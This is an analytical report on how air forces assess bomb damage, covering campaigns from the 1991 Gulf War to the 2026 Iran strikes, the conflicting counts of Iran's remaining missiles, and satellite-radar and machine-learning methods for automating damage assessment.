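The argument that AI frees time for verification also depends on how commanders use that time. Central Command's spokesman said that in Iran, AI let analysts concentrate on verification, but he gave no figures. In Gaza, the officers who spoke to journalists described the opposite. One person familiar with Lavender told the Post that at the start of the war the staff cut the intelligence work in half, which he thought acceptable in wartime, and then "sometimes cut all the work". Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military who believes Western forces must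 adopt AI, told the Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but not, in his view, the quality.

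## How well have air forces known what their strikes destroyed?

Long before they used AI to choose targets, US commanders and intelligence agencies struggled to establish what their strikes had destroyed. They disagreed in 1991 about how many Iraqi tanks they had destroyed, and in 2026 about how many missiles Iran had left.

### Two counts of Iraqi tanks

In the 1991 Gulf War, the US commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, wanted air strikes to destroy about half of Iraq's armour and artillery in the Kuwait area before he sent in ground troops. On the eve of the ground attack, US Central Command counted about 1,700 (40%) of an estimated 4,280 Iraqi tanks as destroyed. The CIA, which relied mainly on satellite images, could confirm only a fraction of those, by some accounts about a third. The dispute reached the White House, which accepted Schwarzkopf's judgement and let the attack go ahead.

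The disagreement came from different standards of proof. The CIA's analysts counted a tank as destroyed when an image showed obvious wreckage, such as a missing turret. But a small guided bomb can burn out a tank and leave a hull that looks intact from orbit. Central Command's staff started with pilots' claims and reduced them, eventually crediting a third of the kills claimed by A-10 pilots and half of those claimed by pilots whose aircraft had filmed the attacks.

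*Assessing Airpower's Effects* (Rauch 2002), a thesis for a US Air Force school, explains why the pilots' evidence was weak. The A-10's camera recorded the release of a weapon but generally not its impact. Some other aircraft filmed the impact, and planners could watch the tape as soon as four hours after landing, but the fireball hid the damage.

Congressional investigators later studied images of three divisions of Iraq's elite Republican Guard and concluded that Central Command had counted at least twice as many destroyed tanks there as the images supported. The discounts had therefore been too small, at least for those divisions. The error did little harm because the ground war ended after 100 hours.

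Analysts also reported physical damage when commanders needed to know whether targets still worked. They described one bridge as 50% destroyed because two of its four spans had fallen, and Schwarzkopf teased his intelligence officer about it, since nobody could drive across the bridge. In another case that Rauch describes, the staff went six days without an adequate assessment of a suspected underground nuclear facility, and the war ended before anyone could recommend a second attack. Aircraft also returned to other targets that did not need another strike, which put their crews at risk needlessly.

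### From Bosnia to the Islamic State

In Bosnia in 1995, even a small bombing campaign overwhelmed the analysts assessing the damage. It lasted 16 days, and commanders kept it so limited that one general could personally oversee the choice of aimpoints. Yet Smith writes that the assessment team received more data from satellites and drones than it could handle. NATO had no permanent assessment staff at its air operations centre and no standard policy for assessing damage.

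NATO still had no such team in place when it began bombing Serbia and Kosovo in 1999. Smith attributes many needless reattacks to slow assessment. These reattacks used up weapons that were already scarce. The US military fired nearly 8,500 guided munitions in 78 days and might have run out after another 30 days at that rate. If one in ten went on a needless reattack, that would be about 850 weapons, or about as many as the US fired in eight days.

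Counts of destroyed Serbian tanks fell as the evidence improved. In June 1999, Pentagon leaders put the number at about 120. In September, after comparing pilots' reports with other evidence, NATO said its aircraft had successfully struck 93. Newsweek reported the following year that Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found only 14 wrecks. The true number is probably between 14 and 93, because the Yugoslav army had time to tow wrecks away before the investigators arrived. It had also built decoys, and a pilot at high altitude could easily count a hit on one as a destroyed tank.

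In Afghanistan in 2001, the US air commander and Central Command disagreed about how many of 25 parked aircraft had been destroyed. Coalition pilots had struck all of them, and the air commander's staff reported all 25 as destroyed. According to Rauch, General Tommy Franks then called to ask why only two had been destroyed. Central Command's assessment cell did not count an aircraft as destroyed until an optical image showed catastrophic damage, and it had few such images. The cell took at least two more days to agree that all 25 had been destroyed.

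The 2003 invasion of Iraq was the best prepared of these campaigns in most respects, but not in damage assessment. In the early days, the volume of strikes overwhelmed the assessment staff, and a historian quoted by Smith writes that air planners "had little sense of the progress they were making". Satellite images arrived too late, so the staff filled some of the gaps with video from the aircraft's targeting pods. Assessment was again improvised in Libya in 2011. Many of Muammar Gaddafi's troops switched to the same kinds of vehicle as the rebels, which made it harder to tell whose vehicle a strike had hit.

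After Libya, the US-based Air Force Targeting Center, which supports air commanders, focused on training and certifying damage analysts and rehearsing the assessment process. Smith credits this work with better assessments of physical damage and loss of function in the war on the Islamic State from 2014 to 2018. But he gives no error rates, and the conditions were easier. The group had no air force and could do little against high-altitude drones, which could watch a target before and after a strike, and the campaign lasted years.

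The improvement did not extend to the third phase of BDA, which covers the effect on the wider enemy system. Smith found no example of a team that had assessed this effectively during a war. His review covers six US-led campaigns and relies mostly on published histories, so it could have missed a success that remains secret. But a commander who knew a campaign was crippling the enemy's system would have had good reason to say so afterwards, and leaders in four of the six campaigns complained that the assessments did not show them how the campaign was going.

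### Why assessment fell behind

Air forces improved their weapons faster than their means of seeing what the weapons did. A guided bomb may leave only a small hole in a roof and do most of its damage inside. Satellite-guided bombs can also hit targets through cloud that stops optical satellites from photographing the result. Crews usually saw where older bombs landed, but they often don't see where satellite-guided ones land.

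Images took too long to reach the people who needed them. During the Vietnam War, the damage report on an anti-aircraft missile site came about 12 hours after an aircraft photographed it, but the enemy could move the missiles in four. In 1991, couriers had to fly reconnaissance film to Riyadh for analysis, and only four of the 12 systems for distributing images in the theatre could exchange them with other systems. Rauch reports that by 2002 an urgent assessment took five to 12 hours and a routine one up to 48. Satellites might pass over a target in good light only twice a day.

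In the Gulf War, U-2 spy planes alone brought back 1.3 million feet of film, and there were too few trained analysts to study it, so more images alone would not have helped. Many analysts had little practice because exercises used made-up damage reports to save time. After the war the Air Force abolished its specialist career for targeting officers, and Smith describes another shortage of qualified damage analysts in 2003.

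There were no common rules for assessing or reporting damage in the 1991 Gulf War. The Joint Staff began writing some after the war, but in 2002 a manual of techniques had been waiting three years for a signature. Without agreed rules, one headquarters could count 25 aircraft destroyed in an attack while another counted two.

Much of the disagreement between headquarters follows a pattern that goes back to the Second World War. Photographs taken during raids were full of smoke and fire, and often suggested more destruction than there was. Specialists who studied later photographs tended to underestimate the damage, because they were required to report only what another interpreter could also see. When US survey teams inspected the bombed sites after the war, they found hidden damage at every type of target, including broken water pipes and electric cables in synthetic oil plants. Counts based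 on crews' reports therefore tend to be too high and those based on cautious reading of images too low, but a commander can't tell from this pattern how far to correct either number.

An enemy can exploit both tendencies. Decoys raise the crews' count. Troops can also make a working site look wrecked, or hide equipment in tunnels, where cameras cannot confirm its loss.

Damage to a whole enemy system is harder to assess because adding up the damaged targets does not give the answer. Suppose strikes wreck 60% of an army's fuel depots. If the army normally fills only a third of its storage, its trucks may keep running. If all its diesel passes through one pumping station, losing that station could stop the trucks even though it is a tiny part of the system. Analysts therefore need the same knowledge of the enemy system as for target development, and must also track how the enemy is adapting.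 Smith raises the possibility that analysts have already reached the limit of what they can know about this in wartime.

### Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025

On 22 June 2025, US bombers dropped 14 of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Iran's uranium enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third nuclear site near Isfahan. President Donald Trump announced the same night that the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment plants. Two days later, CNN and other outlets reported that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated, in a preliminary assessment, that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months.

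The White House rejected the DIA's assessment, and officials stressed that the agency itself had low confidence in it. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, then cited new intelligence that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July the Pentagon estimated the delay to Iran's nuclear program at one to two years.

Physical damage at Fordow was hard to judge because the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were in a hall deep inside a mountain. Satellite images showed the holes where the bombs entered but not the hall. The bombs could have wrecked the centrifuges without a direct hit, because centrifuges spin so fast that a strong shock can ruin them.

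The length of the delay also depended on material and equipment that the bombs had not hit. Iran had about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and international inspectors could no longer verify where it was. It might also have had spare centrifuges elsewhere. The word "obliterated" described the condition of the buildings, not the length of the delay. An estimate of months could be right for how soon Iran might enrich some uranium again, and an estimate of years could be right for rebuilding the plants.

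Later official statements did not settle how long the delay was. *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* (Cooper, 2026), the written testimony of Central Command's head to the Senate, calls the result a "devastating setback" but gives no length of time. In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that more than 80% of Iran's nuclear-industrial base was damaged, according to NDTV's *Trump Claimed US 'Destroyed' Iran's Weapons. It Still Has 2,500 Missiles*. That figure is a share of facilities, which could be high even if the delay was short, or the reverse.

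### How many missiles did Iran have left?

The main aims of the 2026 campaign included destroying Iran's missiles and drones. On 8 April, just after the ceasefire, Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the drone arsenal was mostly gone. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon brass tout destruction of Iran’s drone arsenal* (2026) notes that damage assessments were still to come.

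Almost all the estimates of what remained reached the public through unnamed officials. Reuters' *U.S. can only confirm about a third of Iran's missile arsenal destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026) cited five. CNN's *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues) and CBS News' *Iran's military more capable than Trump administration is publicly acknowledging, sources say* each cited three. Ynet repeated figures from the Wall Street Journal, and The New Arab's *Battered but not broken* (2026) gave figures from US intelligence and military officials.

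In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026), a Washington Post story, described a confidential CIA analysis. Five days later, the Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times story, described further classified assessments. Admiral Brad Cooper responded at a Senate hearing covered by Medill, the news service of a US journalism school. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) summarises a new estimate that the Journal published in November.

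| Date in 2026 | Source | Missiles | Launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Stewart and colleagues (Reuters) | A third certainly destroyed; another third probably damaged, destroyed or buried | No figure |
| 2 April | Britzky and colleagues (CNN) | No figure | About half intact |
| About 10 April | Ynet (Wall Street Journal) | Stock cut by about half | More than half destroyed, damaged or trapped underground |
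| Late April, for the start of the ceasefire | CBS News | About half intact | About half intact |
| 21 April | The New Arab | Up to 70% still accessible | 60% still accessible |
| 6 May | President Trump, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | 18% or 19% left | No figure |
| 7 May | US official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (Washington Post) | About 70% left | About 75% left |
| 12 May | The Philadelphia Inquirer (New York Times) | About 70% left | About 70% left |
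| 14 May | Admiral Cooper, in Medill | Called published figures "not accurate" | Same answer |
| 15 November | Asharq Al-Awsat (Wall Street Journal) | 1,500 to 2,500 missiles | No figure |

The estimated share of its weapons that Iran still had rose from about half in early April to 70% or more in May, partly because US forces had buried many of the weapons instead of destroying them. The Pentagon had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to save some for a possible war in Asia. Officials told the Times that planners therefore often tried to seal the entrances to underground bases. By May, according to the same intelligence, Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile facilities and to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

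Suppose Iran has 100 launchers, and strikes destroy 25 and trap another 25 behind rubble. An analyst could correctly report that half are out of action. If Iran clears the rubble within a month, another analyst could then correctly report that it has 75. An image of a collapsed entrance is good evidence that the bomb hit, but it doesn't show what is behind the rubble or how soon Iran will clear it. Cooper writes that US forces "destroyed or buried" much of Iran's missile force, a phrase that combines permanent losses with ones that may last weeks.

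This may not explain the whole change. The New Nation's *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability*, a fuller copy of the CNN report, adds that the half of the launchers still intact might already include buried ones. If so, digging them out would not have raised the total, and either Iran had repaired damaged launchers by May or analysts had overestimated the damage in April.

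Percentages also depend on how many missiles Iran had before the war, which its enemies did not know. Stewart and colleagues report estimates ranging from 2,500, by Israel's military, to about 6,000. A senior US official told them, "I don't know if we'll ever have an accurate number." If strikes destroyed 1,000 missiles, that would be 40% of the lower estimate but 17% of the higher one.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Cooper writes that US and allied air defences intercepted more than 1,500 ballistic missiles during the campaign. If Iran had started with 2,500, it would have had at most 1,000 (40%) left, even if the bombing had destroyed none on the ground. To fire 1,500 and keep 70%, Iran would have needed at least 5,000 at the start, not counting any it assembled in the meantime. The Reuters figure from March is also hard to reconcile with those from May, because a third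 destroyed and 70% retained already account for the whole stockpile, without the missiles that Iran fired.

The November figures are also hard to reconcile with the usual pre-war estimate of 2,500 missiles. World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Iran had launched more than 2,200 missiles since February and was making about 50 a month. Even if Iran had made 50 a month throughout and US and Israeli strikes had destroyed none, it would have needed about 3,300 at the start to have 1,500 left in mid-November. The 2,500 estimate may cover only medium-range missiles, since Ynet compares it with a remaining stock of more than 1,000 missiles of that type. Analysts may also have raised their estimate of the pre-war stock without newspapers reporting it.

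Cooper may therefore have been right that some of the published numbers were wrong. He did not offer better ones, and told senators that the details were classified, as CBS News reports. He was also judging his own command's campaign, while the officials who leaked the assessments may have had their own reasons to make it look bad. Lieutenant General James Adams, the DIA's director, spoke on the record, telling Congress in April that Iran retained "thousands of missiles and one-way attack" drones, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. His statement rules out that the arsenal was nearly gone, but it combines missiles and drones, so it doesn't show whether Iran had kept half its missiles or 70%.

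US intelligence has low confidence in the November estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 Iranian missiles. In Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*, Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, says such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". Iran has several missile manufacturers, and nobody outside Iran knows how many finished parts it keeps underground.

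### Missiles, launchers, factories and targets

Even accurate figures can seem to conflict when they measure different things. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and 100 launchers, and each launcher fires once a day. It can fire 100 missiles a day for ten days. If it loses half its launchers, it can fire 50 a day for 20 days. If it loses half its missiles instead, it can still fire 100 a day, but only for five days. Destroying launchers helps most when a large salvo could overwhelm air defences, and destroying missiles helps most in a long war. Destroying every missile factory would not immediately reduce the number of missiles or launchers, but the country could not replace the missiles it fired.

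The Pentagon often pointed to the rate of fire. Stewart and colleagues reported that an official said in March that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by about 90% since the start of the war. That was a gain for the people under attack, but a lower rate does not show how many missiles are left. Crews may be unable to reach their launchers or receive orders, or their commanders may be saving missiles for later. In Army Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* (2026), Cooper argues that "it's more than just the numbers", because the strikes had shattered Iran's command and control. If he was right, Iran could have kept 70% of its missiles and still been much less dangerous for a time. The drop in attacks would last only until Iran restored its communications or dug out its launchers.

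Claims about factories changed in both size and wording. 19FortyFive gives an early official figure of 66% of missile and drone production sites destroyed. In April the White House said that the campaign had destroyed more than 85% of Iran's defence industry, while Cooper wrote in May that it had "damaged or destroyed" over 85%. A factory with only a damaged roof would count towards Cooper's total but, if "destroyed" is taken literally, not towards the White House's.

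By November, according to the Bloomberg report, Iran was building missiles at about half its pre-war rate. US officials said that it was largely using parts it had made before the war, so the official percentages could still be correct. A workshop can keep assembling missiles from stored rocket motors after strikes have wrecked the plants that make the motors. If the strikes did as much damage as Cooper says, production should fall when the parts run out, so output in 2027 will be better evidence than output in 2026.

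Reports on Iran's other forces differ for similar reasons. CBS News cites officials who believed that about two-thirds of Iran's air force was still operational, while Cooper writes that its flights had fallen from between 30 and 100 a day to none. Aircraft can survive in shelters but have no usable airfield or fuel. The Pentagon said it had destroyed 92% of the Iranian navy's largest ships, but about 60% of the Revolutionary Guard's separate naval force survived, and its small boats were the ones attacking merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

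The number of targets struck is the easiest figure to collect, because the attacking force plans the strikes itself, but it is the least informative about what the enemy has lost. The Soufan Center (2026) noted in April that after strikes on more than 13,000 targets, US intelligence thought Iran had lost only about half of its missiles and drones. Most of the strikes were aimed at other targets. Cooper lists over 13,500 strikes, of which more than 450, or about one in 30, were on missile storage and systems. Another 1,450 were on weapons factories and 2,000 on command posts and similar structures.

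Officials used the figure of 450 to count different things. FDD's Long War Journal (2026) reports that General Caine spoke of more than 450 missile storage facilities, Cooper wrote of 450 strikes, and the White House announced 450 ballistic missile targets. None of the three figures measures how many missiles were inside the sites.

Outsiders would also need to know how much damage the campaign was supposed to do to judge whether it succeeded. The Pentagon has classified the operation's full mission statement, according to *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury* (Nieberg and Slayton, 2026), which draws on an inspector general's review. In November Trump said he wanted a total victory, "not a 93 per cent victory", but did not explain what the 93% referred to.

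## How can damage assessment be automated?

In several past air wars, film and video of struck targets piled up because there were too few trained people to study them. Software can compare images of thousands of buildings in minutes and mark the ones that changed. Most published methods come from disaster relief, or from researchers who map war damage with free satellite images. Even in disaster relief, experts still produce most damage maps by eye, according to the research review *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026).

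The invented missile store from the earlier example is 60 metres long, 20 wide and 10 high. Two bombs have made two holes and brought down a third of the roof, but the walls stand and the loading crane still runs off a generator.

### What evidence is there?

| Source | What it can reveal | How soon it arrives | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite images | Fallen roofs, craters, rubble, scorch marks | Hours to days, depending on when a satellite passes in daylight | Cloud, smoke, darkness, camouflage, an intact roof over a wrecked interior |
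| Radar satellite images | Changes in the shape or roughness of a surface | Hours to days from commercial satellites, up to 12 days from free ones | Coarse detail, confusing echoes from nearby objects |
| Thermal images | Fires, running engines, warm machinery | Within minutes if a drone is overhead | Cloud, thick walls, decoy heat sources |
| Aircraft and weapon video | Where the weapon hit, later explosions | Live over a data link, or hours after landing | Fireball, smoke, jamming, a recording that stops at impact |
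| Intercepted signals | Whether a radar or headquarters still transmits, what crews report | Minutes to days | Radio silence, encryption, false messages |
| Public photographs and video | Damage to walls and interiors, seen from the ground | Minutes to weeks | Internet shutdowns, censorship, old or wrongly located pictures |

Optical satellite images are the easiest to read, but they are expensive over large areas. Ollie Ballinger estimates in *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2024) that one new set of high-resolution images covering all of Ukraine would cost $13.9 million. Analysts may also miss damage to the sides of buildings when images are taken from directly overhead.

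Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images by sending microwave pulses to the ground from a moving platform, such as a satellite, and recording the echoes. It works at night and through cloud. The European Space Agency provides images from its Sentinel-1 radar satellites for free, but each pixel covers about 10 metres, compared with 30 to 50 centimetres in the best commercial photographs.

At the missile store, a satellite photograph would show the holes and the collapsed part of the roof. The aircraft's video would show the bombs arriving until the fireball hid the building. A thermal camera might detect the generator's exhaust, and someone on an intercepted call might mention four loaded trucks. Of these, only the exhaust and the call are good evidence that the store still works.

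### Comparing a pair of images

Change detection means comparing images of one place from before and after an event to find what changed. In the simplest method, software lines up the two images and subtracts one from the other, pixel by pixel. This worked acceptably with coarse images. *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (2024) explains that in detailed images, differences in reflected light and in how the satellite took each picture interfere with the comparison.

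At half a metre per pixel, the store's roof covers 4,800 pixels, and the fallen third covers 1,600 of them. If the first picture was taken in the morning and the second in the afternoon, both with the sun at 45 degrees, the building's 10-metre-wide shadow moves from one long side to the other. About 2,400 pixels turn from dark to light and another 2,400 from light to dark, so the shadow changes three times as many pixels as the collapse does.

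Object-based methods reduce this problem by grouping pixels into objects, such as roofs, and comparing those. If the software has a map of the store's outline, it can ignore the shadow on the ground and measure change only on the roof. A taller building next door could still cast a shadow on the roof.

Radar works without sunlight, so the sun's shadows do not affect it. The simplest radar comparison divides the echo's strength after the event by its strength before and takes the base-10 logarithm. A doubling of the echo gives about +0.3 and a halving about −0.3. *Damage Proxy Map of the Beirut Explosion on 4th of August 2020* used this measure for the explosion in Beirut's harbour.

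Damage can weaken or strengthen a building's echo. A standing house often returns a strong echo because the pulse bounces off the ground and then the wall, and the echo weakens when the house collapses. The missile store's flat roof reflects most of the pulse away from the satellite, but broken roofing would scatter some of it back, so damage would probably strengthen the echo. Snow, water and roofing material also affect the echo, and the software cannot separate these effects from damage with only two images.

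### Loss of radar coherence

Each pixel in a radar image has a phase as well as a strength. Phase is the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo returned. Sentinel-1's waves are 5.6 centimetres long, so if part of a wall shifts by a centimetre, the phase changes noticeably. Coherence measures how consistent the phase changes between two images are across a small patch of ground. *Rapid flood and damage mapping using synthetic aperture radar*, a study of a typhoon in Japan, gives the formula:

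γ = |⟨c₁c₂\*⟩| ÷ √(⟨c₁c₁\*⟩⟨c₂c₂\*⟩)

c₁ and c₂ can be pictured as arrows for the same pixel in the first and second images. An arrow's length is the strength of the echo, and its direction is the phase. The product c₁c₂\* is an arrow that points in the direction of the phase change. The angle brackets denote the average of these arrows over the patch, and the denominator corrects for overall brightness. The result, γ, lies between 0 and 1.

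If four neighbouring pixels have equally strong echoes and all their phases shift by 10 degrees, coherence is 1 because the shifts are identical. If three phases do not shift and the fourth shifts by 180 degrees, the fourth pixel cancels one of the others and coherence is 0.5. If the phases shift by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, all four pixels cancel out and coherence is 0. Coherence is usually high for an unchanged building and low where rubble has replaced one.

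The typhoon study needed three images, two from before the storm and one from after. The researchers calculated the coherence between the two earlier images as a baseline, then subtracted the coherence between images taken before and after the storm. Suppose the store had a coherence of 0.8 before the strike and 0.5 across it, a loss of 0.3. *Yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion* counted any loss of 0.2 or more as damage, so the store would count as damaged.

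Coherence also drops for reasons other than damage. *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* (2021) lists rain, snow, growing plants, farm work and cars moving in a car park. At a garrison, truck traffic would lower it even without a strike.

The averaging also blurs the coherence map. In one common form of processing, each cell is 40 metres wide. Ballinger found that 98% of the buildings in a sample of war-damaged cities were smaller than one cell. The missile store would cover only about three-eighths of the combined area of two cells, and part of the truck park would probably fill the rest.

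Researchers have nevertheless mapped Gaza this way throughout much of the war. *'Nowhere and no one is safe'*, which covers the war to 22 November 2023, treated a large and lasting drop in coherence as a sign of structural damage. Rinaldo, Alazzeh and colleagues (2026), in *The destruction of Gaza*, used radar images from 62 dates and estimated that the first year of war had damaged 67.9% of the built-up area. The radar maps came roughly weekly, while the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT), whose analysts mark damage by hand on detailed photographs, published maps about every month and a half.

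### Testing a building against its own past

A longer series of images shows how much a building's echo varies when nothing has happened to it. Ballinger's Pixel-Wise T-Test compares a year of Sentinel-1 images from before the war (about 30) with two months of images from afterwards (about five). For each pixel, it divides the change in average echo strength by a measure of this normal variation.

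In one common form of the t-test,

t = (average after − average before) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. Say a pixel on the store's roof averaged 10 before the strike with a standard deviation of 1, and 16 afterwards with a standard deviation of 2. With 30 images before and five after, t is about 6.6, which is very unlikely to be chance. Now take a pixel in the truck park that also goes from 10 to 16 but has a standard deviation of 6 in both periods. Its t is only 2.1, because the echo there always jumps about.

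The satellites view each place from two directions and record two types of echo, which gives four t-values per pixel. The method keeps the largest of the four, regardless of sign, because damage can strengthen or weaken an echo. It then averages these values over the pixels inside each building's outline and marks the building as damaged if the average exceeds a threshold.

The store covers 12 pixels. If the four under the fallen roof score 6.6 and the other eight score 1, the average is about 2.9. A threshold of 2.5 would mark the store as damaged, but a threshold of 3 would miss the damage.

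To check the method, Ballinger compared its results with UNOSAT's marks on 633,199 buildings in 12 cities in Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and Iraq. In Gaza it found 82% of the buildings that UNOSAT had marked, but only 53% of the buildings it flagged had a UNOSAT mark. The Economist had already used the test in 2023 to estimate damage across Ukraine. *تتبّع ما لا يُرى*, egyptintel's Arabic guide to the software, reports that the investigative group Bellingcat has used it for Iran. The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, which matters when the warring sides dispute the damage. But it needs five more images, which take two months to collect, and that is too long for a commander deciding whether to strike the store again.

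Racek, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a faster test in *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war* that needs only one new image after the event. For each pixel, it tracks the coherence between consecutive images and estimates how unusual the latest change is. The method can work with as few as eight earlier images and needs no training examples of damaged buildings. Because it uses Sentinel-1 images taken 12 days apart, the store's result could still arrive almost two weeks after the strike.

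The output is a p-value for each pixel, roughly the chance of seeing a change that large if nothing had happened there. Racek and colleagues combine these with a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the smallest values, so partial damage stands out more than it would in a plain average. If four of the store's 12 pixels had a p-value of 0.001 and the other eight had 0.5, the combined figure would be 0.003.

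In Beirut, the test marked 361 buildings as destroyed in the 12 days that included the explosion, and an average of about 11 in other periods. Some of the detections in other periods were probably building sites, because construction also changes coherence. In Mariupol, the test showed destruction moving across the city centre over several weeks in 2022.

### Networks trained on graded pictures

A neural network learns what damage looks like from examples that people have labelled. The standard set is xBD, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit created for a 2019 competition called xView2. It holds 11,034 pairs of satellite photographs from before and after 19 natural disasters. The labels cover over 425,000 buildings, although some papers give 850,000, perhaps because they count each building in both pictures. People traced the outline of every building and gave it one of four grades:

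- No damage
- Minor damage, such as missing roof elements or visible cracks
- Major damage, such as the partial collapse of a wall or roof
- Destroyed, such as a complete collapse

During training, the network predicts a grade, compares it with the human label and adjusts millions of internal numbers to reduce the error. After many repetitions, it can grade unlabelled pictures. The winning entry in xView2 located the buildings, then graded each one.

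Many designs run the before and after pictures through the same network and compare the patterns it extracts, such as edges and textures, instead of raw pixels. This makes the result less sensitive to shadows and to slight misalignment between the pictures. *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022), a survey for the Pentagon, describes a Google team's test of four designs on images of the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. The best design subtracted the patterns in one picture from those in the other.

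The store in the earlier example, with a third of its roof collapsed, would count as "major damage" in xBD, but the analysts graded it as moderate. Even a network that reproduced xBD's labels perfectly would therefore need its grades converted to the military scale. Its training images would also show damage from floods, fires, storms, earthquakes and volcanoes, which rarely leave a small hole above a wrecked room. Networks often do worse on kinds of damage and places that were not in their training data.

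xBD labels only buildings, but military targets also include bridges, runways, vehicles and tunnels. In *AI and Remote Sensing for Resilient and Sustainable Built Environments*, El Joulani, Kalganova and colleagues (2025) found few studies that apply AI to radar images of damaged bridges.

### Can free images replace expensive ones?

Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*, tested whether a neural network could find damaged buildings in free satellite images. They matched the xBD photographs with Sentinel-1 radar images and Sentinel-2 optical images. They excluded three tornadoes that predated the satellites, leaving 10,315 image pairs from 16 disasters.

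At 10 metres per pixel, a house covers only a few pixels, so the researchers merged the three damage grades into one. The network labelled each pixel as background, intact building or damaged building. In one test, it had trained on other parts of the same disasters, as if relief workers had labelled one district and wanted software to label the rest. In the other, it had not trained on any part of the disasters.

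The researchers found that networks could map damage fairly well in many of the disasters. ChangeMamba, a sophisticated recent design, did best on familiar disasters but poorly on new ones, where a simpler network that first located buildings and then classified the damage performed better. Large models that other groups had already trained on huge numbers of satellite images added little. The researchers suspect that ChangeMamba had memorised features of particular places.

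This suggests that an air force could use free images to survey a large area, for example to see which districts of a city are damaged. The images are much less useful for assessing the store, because its roof covers 12 pixels at this resolution and the output has no separate grade for a partial collapse.

### What should the software produce?

Studies of damage assessment are hard to compare because their tasks differ. Cioppa and colleagues organise their review around data, evaluation and methods, and argue that researchers first need to agree on the task. They distinguish four versions of the task.

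| Task | Output for the missile store |
|---|---|
| Detect damage in a section of an image | "Damage present", without saying which building |
| Grade a section of an image | "Major damage", even if the section also contains an intact guardroom |
| Label every pixel | A map of damaged pixels, in which the store may merge with a garage that touches it |
| Find and grade each building | An outline of the store with its own grade |

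The review recommends the last version because the people who use the results think in terms of buildings. It also recommends a definition that works with any available sensor and does not require an earlier picture, which may not be available after a disaster. An air force usually has earlier pictures of its planned targets, but perhaps not of a launcher that a crew found an hour ago.

The review criticises the grade "possibly damaged", used in some datasets, because it describes the labeller's doubt rather than the building's condition. US military analysts avoid this problem by recording damage and confidence separately. The review also considers a single overall score too fragile a basis for ranking methods and proposes using several. This would matter to a commander too, because one average score can hide whether software more often misses damage, which leads to needless second strikes,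 or reports too much, which leaves working targets alone. The review found that new methods still have difficulty with unfamiliar events and regions.

### What armed forces use, test and fund

Ukraine uses a video-based system every day. Drone units upload footage of their strikes to Delta, the shared battlefield map, and staff check the footage. Units earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange those points for drones and other equipment on Brave1, an official online market. Destroying a tank earns more points than damaging one.

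Software handles the uploads and accounts, and people judge the video. The evidence arrives quickly because the unit already has a drone overhead. The points encourage crews to keep filming after the strike, but also to claim as much damage as possible, and two units may submit the same tank. Crews earn no points for misses, so the uploads cannot be used to measure how often strikes fail. The scheme works better for vehicles and troops in the open than for a store whose crane is under a roof.

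Maven Smart System is also in use and stores damage assessments, but it is unclear how much of the assessment it automates. In CBS News' March 2026 report *How the military is using AI in war*, the analyst Aaron McLean said that algorithms assess damage "nearly instantly". He gave no figures, and the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using AI in Iran. NGA, the agency that built Maven's image models, says the models find, identify and track objects. A model that recognises buildings well could still be poor at judging how badly a bomb has damaged them.

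Emergency workers used leading xView2 entries to grade damage automatically during the California wildfires of 2020, and Knight lists NGA and the California Air National Guard among the competition's end users. Carnegie Mellon University describes models, developed with input from US emergency agencies, that grade damage to buildings and roads in drone images in under ten minutes. In disaster relief, these users seldom face smoke screens, decoys or gunfire aimed at their drones.

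The US Air Force has tested using aircraft radar to assess bomb damage. In an exercise described in Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force uses cutting-edge SAR mapping technology in bomb hit assessment*, two F-15E jets dropped live satellite-guided bombs. Other aircraft, including F-35s, U-2s and drones, then made radar maps to judge whether the bombs had hit and destroyed their targets. This could help when bombs fall through cloud and cameras cannot follow them. The exercise tested the sensors, and an analyst or a program would still have to interpret the maps.

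Several US projects are still at the research stage. On 18 March 2021 the Air Force gave the software company Kitware a contract called "Artificial Intelligence – Battle Damage Assessment". The notice, copied in SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists an award of $150,000, but Federal Compass' *Artificial Intelligence Battle Damage Assessment* lists $1.5 million in total and an expected end date of September 2024. The smaller sum may have been a first instalment. Athenium Analytics also won an Air Force award to adapt its commercial software for inspecting damaged buildings, according to Inknowvation.

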